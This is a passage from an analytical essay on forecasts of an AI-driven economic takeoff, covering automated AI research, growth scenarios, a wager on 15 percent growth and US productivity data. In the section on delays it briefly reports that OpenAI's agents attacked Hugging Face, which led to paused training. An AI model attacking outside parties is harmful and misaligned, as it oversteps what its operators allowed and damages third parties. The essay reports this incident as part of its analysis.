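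The table applies this method to other inputs. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4 in spring 2026, and 1.04 is roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, which is based on METR's trial with software developers.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of the gain | Uplift reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 months | Spring 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | Spring 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | Spring 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | Spring 2030 |
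| 2 | 10 months | Early 2030 |

The forecast depends much more on whether the uplift keeps growing at the same rate than on how large it is today. Reducing today's uplift from 100 percent to 4 percent delays the date by only about two years, because exponential growth soon makes up the difference.

Other evidence from OpenAI fits an uplift near the middle of the table. The company asked 101 research employees what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 percent of their team or 30 percent of its computing power. If 60 percent of a team with agents can do as much as the whole team without them, the agents make people about 1.7 times as productive. The AI Futures Project reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately gave the same estimate.

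The group also extrapolated METR's horizons and the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. All three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo finds this reassuring, but the forecasters chose many of the inputs themselves and acknowledge they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Kokotajlo also compares events with AI 2027, a scenario he co-wrote in 2025 about AI taking over AI research. Progress has been about 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario. At 75 percent of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

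AI companies have similar expectations. OpenAI's September 2026 post *Research acceleration* gives March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher. According to The Decoder, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said in May that the chance of AI building its own successor without human involvement was about 30 percent by 2027 and roughly 60 percent by the end of 2028.

Panels of outside experts give much later dates. In a survey in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

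| Forecaster | Event | Date or odds |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2030 |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
| Clark | AI builds its successor alone | About 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Expert panel | AI outperforms most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 |

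Some of the difference comes from the events themselves. An Automated Coder could exist years before AI outperforms most lawyers and teachers, and it would still need people to choose which ideas to pursue. OpenAI's researchers say that people came up with most of the key ideas behind its recent models. But one specialist credited an agent with important ideas, and another doubted that human judgement would stay ahead for long.

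Some forecasters have recently been too cautious. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, before METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled. Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation puts fully automated self-improvement less than a year away. But one acceleration is a weak basis for predicting the next, particularly since METR had to leave the evidence about bottlenecks out of its public report.

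Automation by about 2030 is a reasonable expectation if current trends continue. Those trends have depended on rapid growth in chips and spending, which also pays for a growing amount of AI research work. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 worth of agents a day at the company's public prices, up from $1,500 in September. At October's rate, that comes to about $600,000 over a year of 250 working days.

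### The odds of the whole chain

The probability of a takeoff by this route is the product of the probabilities of the four claims. The table shows two sets of illustrative probabilities.

| Claim | Cautious supporter | Confident supporter |
|---|---|---|
| AI research is automated by about 2030 | 60% | 90% |
| The loop sustains itself | 50% | 80% |
| Automation spreads beyond software | 60% | 80% |
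| Output responds within a few years | 70% | 80% |
| All four | 13% | 46% |

The cautious supporter's first two figures are close to published estimates. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project gives a 60 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, and Davidson and colleagues give about a 50 percent chance that automated software research would accelerate by itself. Such acceleration is far from certain, since Cunningham and colleagues estimate 9 percent, below the threshold of 15 percent.

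Someone can find every claim in the chain likely and still consider a takeoff unlikely. For the probability of a takeoff to exceed 50 percent, the four claims need an average probability of about 84 percent. But each probability should be conditional on the earlier claims having come true. AI that keeps improving itself would probably get better at designing robots too, so the third claim is more likely if the second holds. Multiplying estimates that ignore this would make the overall probability too low.

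The chain also leaves out ways to reach a takeoff without a self-sustaining research loop. AI could improve steadily through human research and growing investment in chips until it can do a large share of ordinary work. A research loop too weak to sustain itself would still speed this up. The chip loops, or machines that build more machines, could then drive growth.

In the cautious case, there is a 30 percent chance that AI automates research but the loop fades. If a fifth of those cases still led to a takeoff, the total would rise by 6 percentage points. There is also a 40 percent chance that AI research is not automated by 2030. If one in twenty of those cases led to a takeoff, that would add another 2 points, bringing the total to about 21 percent. The same assumptions raise the confident supporter's total from 46 to 50 percent. The other routes add less there because the first two claims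 rarely fail. No route leads to a takeoff if either of the last two claims fails, meaning that automation doesn't spread or output doesn't respond.

### Forecasts of economic growth

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points. AI Frontiers calculates that the gap in US output between the lowest and highest forecasts would approach a quadrillion dollars by 2035, more than the world now produces in a decade.

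Many of the highest growth figures come from people in the AI industry. Moll and Imas cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who says AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, the author of *Situational Awareness*, writes that growth could reach 30 percent or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Economists have produced high figures too. Cunningham (2025) lists a model by Korinek and Suh in which AI adds 18 percentage points to growth but wages fall by about 85 percent once automation passes a critical level.

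In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) describe in more detail what double-digit growth by 2030 would require. Several of them work at Anthropic, while Jones also co-wrote the weak-links model in which AI raises output by only 4 percent by 2040. They compare three scenarios for the United States.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can affect by 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
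| How often people use AI for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to January 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

By their estimates, AI could affect 14 percent of tasks in mid-2026, and people used it for a tenth of those, or 1.4 percent of all tasks. For the extreme scenario to happen, that share has to grow 21-fold in three and a half years, or about 2.4-fold a year. For the substantial scenario, it has to grow 1.8-fold a year.

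Growth of 15 percent also requires heavy investment. The capital stock ends up 56 percent larger than it would be without AI. If investors respond less to higher returns, the gain in GDP falls from 32 to 21 percent.

Research contributes almost nothing to this growth. By 2030, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger than it would be without AI, because physical tasks still hold research back and better ideas take years to accumulate. Korinek and colleagues say this is probably an underestimate, since they leave out some of the feedback between research and automation. Even so, in their model, automating existing work can raise growth from 2 to 15 percent. But the model may implicitly assume that AI is improving itself. Anthropic says in *What will our economic future look like?* that the extreme scenario would probably depend on such self-improvement, which would explain why AI's abilities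 advance so quickly.

This acceleration could not continue indefinitely, because the model has no robots and limits AI to cognitive work, which makes up 62 percent of tasks. After 2030, AI's share of tasks could only double about once more. The gains on each task could keep growing, but physical work would come to limit productivity growth.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, but they asked 10,980 American adults five questions about AI's abilities, use and effects. For the 3,259 people who answered all five, they used the model to calculate the growth those answers implied for 2030. The median was 5.3 percent, close to the substantial scenario, and a quarter of these people gave answers that imply about 10 percent or more.

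Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked people for growth forecasts directly. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants judged the likelihood of three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
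- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs of up to five days, and robotic taxis can drive wherever people can.
- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and can complete years of research in months or even days.

The economists gave these scenarios average probabilities of 39, 47 and 14 percent. The next table shows the median forecasts of annual GDP growth, first overall and then assuming the rapid scenario comes true.

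| Group | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 | 2025–2029, rapid | 2045–2049, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The forecasts for the 2020s are a poor guide to growth after AI reaches the rapid scenario, because that might not happen until the end of 2030, so the later forecasts are more useful. The typical economist expects growth of only 3.5 percent some fifteen years after machines surpass people at most tasks, which is inconsistent with a later takeoff as well as an early one. Even the AI experts expect growth far below the 10 to 15 percent that Amodei considers possible. Economists' median forecast for labour productivity growth in the rapid scenario is 3.2 percent by 2030 and 4 percent by 2050, compared with 1.9 percent in 2025.

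There is considerable uncertainty around the medians. When Karger and colleagues combined the economists' forecasts for the rapid scenario, the result was a one in ten chance of growth above 8.4 percent in the late 2040s. Only about 3 percent of the experts contacted completed the survey, and the researchers weighted the economists' answers to correct for differences in experience and location. The survey ended before most of 2026's advances in AI, although these should matter less to forecasts that already assume rapid progress.

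### Why technologists and economists still disagree

After comparing published forecasts, Cunningham concluded in 2025 that the two sides disagreed mainly about how capable AI would become and agreed on most of the economics. If so, the dispute should shrink as AI improves. Karger and colleagues tested this by asking respondents to assume the same AI progress, but found that disagreement about long-run growth came mainly from different beliefs about how very capable AI would affect the economy.

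Their test is imperfect, since people may say they accept a scenario while imagining a weaker AI. Someone who really pictured cheap robots in any factory might find 3.5 percent growth hard to defend. But Moll and Imas believe an explosion in AI capabilities has already begun, and they still don't expect double-digit growth. So the dispute may continue even if AI gets better.

Economists and technologists also choose different precedents. Economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues most often pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. Technologists reply that earlier machines are a poor guide because AI could replace workers altogether, including those who would have to adapt businesses to it. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement largely to the weight that economists give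 to weak links, the tasks that limit output even when others improve.

In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate with Tamay Besiroglu, the economist Matt Clancy accepted that growth has accelerated in the past and that poorer countries have sometimes grown by more than 10 percent a year while catching up. He thought this made another acceleration possible, but objected that none of these episodes is usually attributed to a sudden influx of intelligence. Besiroglu could fairly answer that there has never been such an influx to observe, though argument alone can't settle how much weight these precedents deserve.

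Moll and Imas suggest that people in the AI industry generalise from their immediate surroundings. A programmer whose own work has changed completely in a year may expect the same in hospitals and on building sites. They also mention motivated reasoning and the appeal of elegant growth theory. These explanations may be right, but they don't show that the industry's forecasts are wrong, and economists could equally be generalising from a century of steady growth.

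Economic data don't yet help much in judging whether a takeoff will come within a few years. Korinek and colleagues find that almost all the difference between their three scenarios comes after 2027, so people who expect a takeoff and people who doubt it can predict much the same figures until then.

### A bet on 15 percent growth

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of three linked monetary bets agreed in August 2026. Samuel Albanie, Tom Cohen and the philosopher William MacAskill bet on fast growth, and Ben Moll and Andrew Ho bet against it.

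| Bets on fast growth | Stake | Bets against | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill | $10,000 | Moll | $40,000 |
| Albanie | $25,000 | Ho | $100,000 |
| Cohen | $25,000 | Ho | $100,000 |

The first side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Only people count towards the population, even if official statistics someday include AI systems. The stakes rise with inflation. If MacAskill wins, Moll will pay a charity working on AI safety or similar risks. Nobody has put the money aside, so the bet relies on the participants' honour.

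At odds of four to one, a bet on fast growth breaks even if its probability is 20 percent, so MacAskill doesn't have to believe that 15 percent growth is likely. The odds are also an imperfect guide to anyone's beliefs. Money is worth less to a winner in a booming economy, and worth nothing if AI causes a catastrophe, so people would be reluctant to bet on fast growth unless they thought its probability was well above 20 percent.

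In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, MacAskill's side would win narrowly in early 2030. The reported growth of 15.4 percent is a logarithmic change, equivalent to an ordinary increase of 16.6 percent, or about 16 percent per person. The other two scenarios fall far short of the threshold. A takeoff could also be too gradual for MacAskill's side to win. If growth per person rose from 3 percent in 2027 to 13 percent in 2033, Moll would win despite one of the fastest accelerations in history.

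An earlier bet between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders, described in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, allows much more time. Barnett can win if world output exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30 percent in any year before 2043. The longer deadline makes slow adoption less of an obstacle for Barnett than for MacAskill, but Barnett needs twice as much growth, measured across the whole world.

### What could delay the chain

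The AI Futures Project's dates assume that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible. This was already not quite true in 2026. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI also paused other training of its most capable models and their use with tools. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, and that AI executives jointly called for a slowdown.

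Stopping models from using tools directly affects the research loop, because AI agents need tools to write code and run experiments. But by November, OpenAI was already discussing the ideas behind a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the pauses had not held it back for long. If task horizons double every four months, a two-week pause delays progress by about an eighth of a doubling, while a two-year pause by all leading developers would delay it by six doublings.

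Competition makes a long pause difficult. The AI Futures Project cites an estimate that Chinese developers are about seven months behind American ones. If American companies alone paused for longer than that, they could lose their lead. A delay of several years would therefore probably require an international agreement or an accident serious enough to change governments' minds. If the chance of such a delay were 25 percent, the cautious supporter's first probability would fall from 60 to 45 percent, and the total for the chain from 13 to 9 percent.

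Shortages of electricity, chips or capital could slow progress without anyone choosing to slow it. Cunningham and colleagues warn that electricity, capital and the growth of the wider economy may limit future computing power, which past improvements in algorithms also depended on. If local opposition or a lack of electricity forces a company to cancel a large data centre, Epoch AI's estimates suggest that a replacement could take two or three years. The company would keep its existing chips, so its progress would slow rather than stop. In the uplift calculation, if the gain doubles every ten months instead of every five, Kokotajlo's date moves from spring 2028 to early 2030. That is still early enough for the first claim but leaves less time for the others.

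Regulation is more likely to delay what the last two claims predict, because a government can restrict the use of AI in medicine or transport while letting AI companies automate their own research. Businesses may also be slow to adopt AI even where the law allows it. Korinek told Michigan Public that AI won't have an economic impact if it "can do amazing things but nobody uses it" (*A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact*, 2026).

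Very fast growth could also turn voters against automation. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, 18 percent of people in cognitive occupations are unemployed by 2030, and those who still have jobs earn slightly less than in 2026. Keeping this group's income at the level it would have reached without AI would take transfers worth about 9 percent of GDP, roughly as much as Social Security and Medicare combined. The economy could afford this because the total gain is almost three times these workers' loss. But Korinek and colleagues point out that governments have mostly failed to compensate workers in past upheavals, such as the surge of imports from China. If governments failed again, millions of office workers would have good reason to support limits on AI just as growth was accelerating.

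## Whether productivity growth is accelerating yet

American labour productivity has grown faster since 2019 than it did between 2007 and 2019, but only at about its average rate since 1947. A takeoff would require the growth rate to keep rising, and the official figures up to the third quarter of 2026 don't show that. The United States is a good place to look for this because it has many of the leading AI companies and publishes detailed productivity statistics every quarter.

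### The official figures

In the latest figures, for the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The higher headline figure of 3.6 percent, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity* page, is an annualised rate, the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a whole year. The actual rise over those three months was about 0.9 percent.

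Quarterly rates of productivity growth swing too much to reveal a trend. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published in September, the rates for all private business in 2025 were −1.0, 4.5, 5.2 and 1.6 percent. Growth over four quarters is steadier. It was 3.2 percent at the start of 2024, 2.0 percent a year later and 2.1 percent in mid-2026.

The next table comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), published in March. It covers private business outside farming.

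| Period | Labour productivity growth per year | TFP growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| 2000–2007 | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 2019–2025 | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2025 | 2.2% | 0.8% |

Productivity growth in 2019–2025 was faster than in the slow years after 2007 but still slower than in 2000–2007, before generative AI was available. About half of the 2019–2025 period had also passed before ChatGPT came out. So far, the recovery looks like a one-time increase to a normal rate.

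TFP growth swings especially widely from year to year. In FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* data, it was 3.9 percent in 2021, −1.1 percent in 2022 and 1.6 percent in 2023, so even a five-year average could easily be off by half a percentage point. That is more than the improvement in TFP growth since 2007–2019. The pandemic exaggerated the swings, but they could still obscure a modest effect of AI for years.

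The statistics also change after publication. In November, the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of labour productivity growth to 3.2 percent for 2024 and 2.3 percent for 2025, according to the Polish newspaper Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*. The Bureau also raised its estimate of annualised growth in the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4 to 2.1 percent. Its *Revised total factor productivity 2024* (2025) raised private business TFP growth for 2024 by 0.2 points, nine months after the first estimate. An upward revision of the same size would bring TFP growth for 2025 to 1.0 percent, still well below the 2024 rate.

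### The dispute over 2025

Early in 2026, the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued that the gains from AI had started to show, because US productivity growth had roughly doubled to 2.7 percent in 2025. The first official estimate, published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics on 5 March, seemed to support him: productivity had risen by 2.8 percent between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025. Less than three weeks later, the Bureau cut its estimate of output growth in the final quarter from 2.6 to 1.5 percent and its estimate of productivity growth over the year to 2.5 percent, as FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026) reports.

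Whether growth doubled depends heavily on the comparison. A rate of 2.7 percent is nearly twice the 1.5 percent of 2007–2019, but not much above the average of 2.1 percent since 1947. By the revised annual averages, growth slowed from 3.2 percent in 2024 to 2.3 percent in 2025. Comparing the final quarters of each year is slightly more favorable to Brynjolfsson, with growth rising from 2.3 percent in 2024 to 2.5 percent in 2025 in the September figures for all private business.

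A second objection is that higher output per hour need not come from better technology. A café that serves 20 percent more customers with the same staff and coffee machine has raised its productivity by 20 percent just by being busier. The Bureau lists capacity use and worker effort among the influences on its figures.

The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a TFP series, developed by the economist John Fernald, that tries to remove this effect:

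adjusted TFP growth = TFP growth − growth in utilisation

Utilisation is how intensively businesses use their existing workers and machines. If TFP grows by 1.5 percent and utilisation by 1 percent, technology and other lasting improvements account for only the remaining 0.5 percent. Nobody can observe effort directly, so the method infers it largely from hours per worker. When orders pick up, businesses usually extend their staff's hours before hiring, and people and machines tend to work harder at the same time.

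If AI let office workers go home early, the shorter hours would look like slack, and the adjusted series would overstate how much of the growth came from technology. But the adjustment is useful for a year like 2025. Businesses can't have become 1 percent worse at producing things early in the year and 5 percent better by the summer, so some of the movement must come from utilisation or data errors.

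Even the unadjusted TFP figures count against Brynjolfsson's reading. TFP growth fell from 1.5 percent in 2024 to 0.8 percent in 2025. The contribution from capital per hour worked also fell, from 1.1 to 0.9 percentage points. He could otherwise have argued that AI's benefits appear there, since spending on AI often counts as capital.

Other figures support him better. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* commentary reports that growth has strengthened across the main business sectors since the instability of early 2025. Productivity at nonfinancial corporations, which produce about half of GDP, rose 3.1 percent in the year to mid-2026. If that continued for several years and spread to other businesses, it would be a substantial improvement, but steady growth of 3 percent would not be a takeoff.

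### Where productivity is rising

If AI is already raising productivity, the gains should appear first in the industries that use it most. *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026), a FRED Blog post from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, finds this pattern in the information sector, where productivity has grown much faster since generative AI arrived than it usually does, and much faster than in the economy as a whole.

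The timing is consistent with AI being the cause, but layoffs after a hiring boom can also raise output per worker. A single sector has little effect on the national rate, because each industry counts only in proportion to its size.

Elsewhere the gains are uneven. In the Bureau's industry figures for 2025, productivity rose in 35 of 46 trade industries, but in only 15 of 30 selected service industries and 41 of 85 manufacturing and mining industries. Wholesale productivity rose by 4.4 percent, while productivity in manufacturing as a whole has grown by only about 0.5 percent a year since 2019.

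Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* that AI has been visible in the statistics for longer than this. US labour productivity grew by 0.8 percent a year in 2012–2017 and by 2.0 percent a year in 2017–2024. They estimate that making and using software accounts for half of the growth in the second period and half of the acceleration (about 0.6 percentage points). They start the second period in 2017 because Google researchers published the Transformer that year.

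The 0.6 points are closer to an upper limit on AI's effect than an estimate of it, because they include payroll programs, online shops and every other kind of software, and few businesses used language models before 2023. Growth in the earlier period was also unusually weak, which makes later growth look stronger by comparison.

Bontadini and colleagues explain more convincingly why AI could act faster than steam. An industry whose productivity rises by 10 percent a year adds 0.4 points to national growth if it makes up 4 percent of output, but only 0.01 points if it makes up 0.1 percent. Steam engine production took about a century to reach 4 percent of GDP, whereas software production is already about that large in some countries. Even so, they expect AI to add at most about 1 point a year to American productivity growth in the long run.

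### Twelve signs of a takeoff

The Takeoff Tracker, run by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, looks beyond productivity to other things that should change if AI-driven growth became explosive. Three of its twelve indicators come from Nordhaus, who proposed six signs of an economic singularity. These were the ratings in June 2026:

| Indicator | Evidence for a takeoff |
|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral |
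| TFP growth | Neutral |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Neutral |
| Capital share of income | Strong |
| Capital share along the electronics supply chain | Neutral |
| Highest such share in any sector | Neutral |
| Information equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild |
| Software as a share of software and research capital | Mild |
| Software and research as a share of business capital | Strong |
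| Primary energy consumption | Neutral |
| Electricity generation | Mild |

The Lab saw no decisive evidence of a takeoff and rated labour productivity neutral, although Brynjolfsson, who directs it, defends that reading of 2025.

The Lab rates each indicator by comparing it with its earlier behaviour:

1. It fits a straight line to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and estimates how far the indicator tends to stray from the line and for how long.
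2. It simulates thousands of paths the indicator might have taken after 2019 if it had gone on fluctuating around the line's value in 2010.
3. It compares the latest one-year average with those paths. A value in the top 5 percent is strong evidence and one in the next 15 percent is mild. The bottom 20 percent counts as evidence against a takeoff, and everything in between is neutral.

Because of the second step, an old trend can count as strong evidence. In an invented example, a share was 40 percent in 2010 and has always risen by 0.2 points a year, so it reaches 43.2 percent in 2026. If ordinary fluctuations around 40 percent would take the share above 42 percent only one time in twenty, the rating is "strong", even though the share has only continued its earlier trend.

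The Lab chose this method deliberately. The capital share would approach 100 percent in a full takeoff, so the Lab considers a long, persistent rise relevant evidence. Under the same rule, an indicator that was falling before 2019 has to rise above its 2010 level before it counts in favour. But a persistent rise can be slow. At 0.2 points a year, the share in the example would take almost 300 years to reach 100 percent.

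Both strong ratings in June were for trends of this kind. The Lab says the capital share and the share of software and research in business capital are continuing their historical rise. The Bureau's data are consistent with the rise in the capital share, as labour's share of business output was 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

Chance could explain some of the other ratings. If nothing had changed since 2010 and the indicators were independent, two or three of the twelve would still be expected to rate as mild or strong, and five or more would do so about 7 percent of the time. The indicators aren't independent, though, since a boom in data centres raises both information equipment and electricity use. Such a boom shows that companies are investing heavily in AI, but it doesn't show that the investment has raised growth.

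The Lab left out three of Nordhaus's signs. It considers the first, the ease of replacing labour with capital, too hard to measure regularly. The second, capital per unit of output, could move either way, because businesses might first accumulate machines that produce little and later get far more output from each one. The third is productivity growth that official accounts miss, which the Lab hopes to add through its GDP-B project.

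### What investors seem to expect

The real interest rate, the rate after inflation, is the only one of the twelve that depends directly on expectations. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save today, so borrowers have to offer them more interest. The Lab credits Chow and colleagues (2025) with a formal version of this argument. A takeoff would also raise interest rates once it began, because new machines would earn higher returns and companies would compete for money to buy them.

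A simple calculation shows how large the effect of expectations could be. Suppose people discount the future by 1 percent a year and value an extra dollar half as much when they are twice as rich. Consumption grows by 2 percent a year without a takeoff, but with one, growth rises to 30 percent a year after five years and stays there for the next five.

| Chance that investors give to a takeoff | Ten-year real interest rate |
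|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 7.6% |
| 100% | 16% |

If investors were confident of a takeoff within five years, the effect on the interest rate would be obvious. If they saw only a 10 percent chance, the rate would rise by less than one point, and government borrowing or a change in monetary policy could easily raise it as much. The Lab found the rate elevated in June but not clearly outside its historical range. This is evidence against the idea that investors confidently expect explosive growth, though they may still think it possible.

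Investors can be wrong, and even if they are right, interest rates are an imperfect measure of the growth they expect. Workers who fear losing their jobs to AI may save more, which pushes rates down. People who expect the gains to go to others have no reason to save less. People who think AI might kill them have less reason to save, so high rates could reflect fear of a catastrophe as well as hope of a boom.

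### What executives report

Businesses could notice the effect of AI before statisticians do, but when Yotzov and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 5,000 executives, most had seen no effect so far.

That would be surprising if a takeoff were already in progress, but it is consistent with a moderate gain. If companies producing 15 percent of output had raised their productivity by 10 percent over three years, and all the others had gained nothing, national productivity would be 1.5 percent higher, or half a percentage point a year. Most executives would correctly report no effect, and economists would struggle to detect that gain in such noisy data.

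Executives may also overlook small gains. An accountant who saves half an hour a day might use it to check the accounts more carefully, and the chief executive would see no change in productivity. But people closer to the work aren't necessarily better judges, since software developers have overestimated how much time AI saves them.

### Why the figures could lag

In 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Productivity growth picked up roughly a decade later. Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, expects AI to take five to eight years, compared with the fifteen he allows for computers. This is a guess based partly on what he sees among customers of the AI company he founded, so he has an interest in the forecast.

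One explanation for such delays is the productivity J-curve, which Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named for the way measured productivity dips before it climbs. Suppose a company has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 of goods a year. It takes ten of them off their usual work to clean up data, redesign procedures and train colleagues to use AI. Sales fall from $10 million to $9 million, and measured productivity falls too, because national accounts don't record most of this work as investment. When the ten return, everyone is 15 percent more productive and the company produces $11.5 million.

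Measured productivity then jumps by 28 percent in one step, nearly twice the real improvement. Under the J-curve, measured productivity can therefore understate the gains from AI at first and overstate them later. If many companies finished reorganising at about the same time, measured growth would rise for a few years, and people could easily mistake this for the start of a takeoff.

Other gains may never appear in the statistics. Somebody who asks a chatbot about a tenancy agreement instead of paying a lawyer $300 is probably better off, but GDP is $300 lower. The Bureau's business sector also covers only about 77 percent of GDP, because it excludes government and non-profit institutions. If AI helped teachers in state schools or nurses in a charity hospital, measured business productivity would not change.

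AI spending can also make growth look better than it is. Data centre construction counts towards GDP as investment even if the AI never makes anyone more productive. Messer argues that underlying growth would look even flatter without this construction.

Ordinary growth figures are therefore weak evidence for or against a takeoff that has yet to begin. Companies that are reorganising around a revolutionary technology can produce the same statistics for years as companies that have bought a mildly useful one. Suppose someone gives a takeoff by the early 2030s a 20 percent chance, and thinks the probability of seeing figures like today's is 90 percent if a takeoff is coming and 95 percent if it isn't. The data should lower their estimate only to about 19 percent.

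Delays and missing data become a weaker explanation for slow measured growth as time passes. Measurement error could account for half a percentage point of missing growth, but not for failing to detect an economy growing by 15 percent a year. If AI could do most office work by 2030 and productivity were still growing by 2 percent a year several years later, an undetected takeoff would be much less plausible than a disappointing technology or very persistent bottlenecks.
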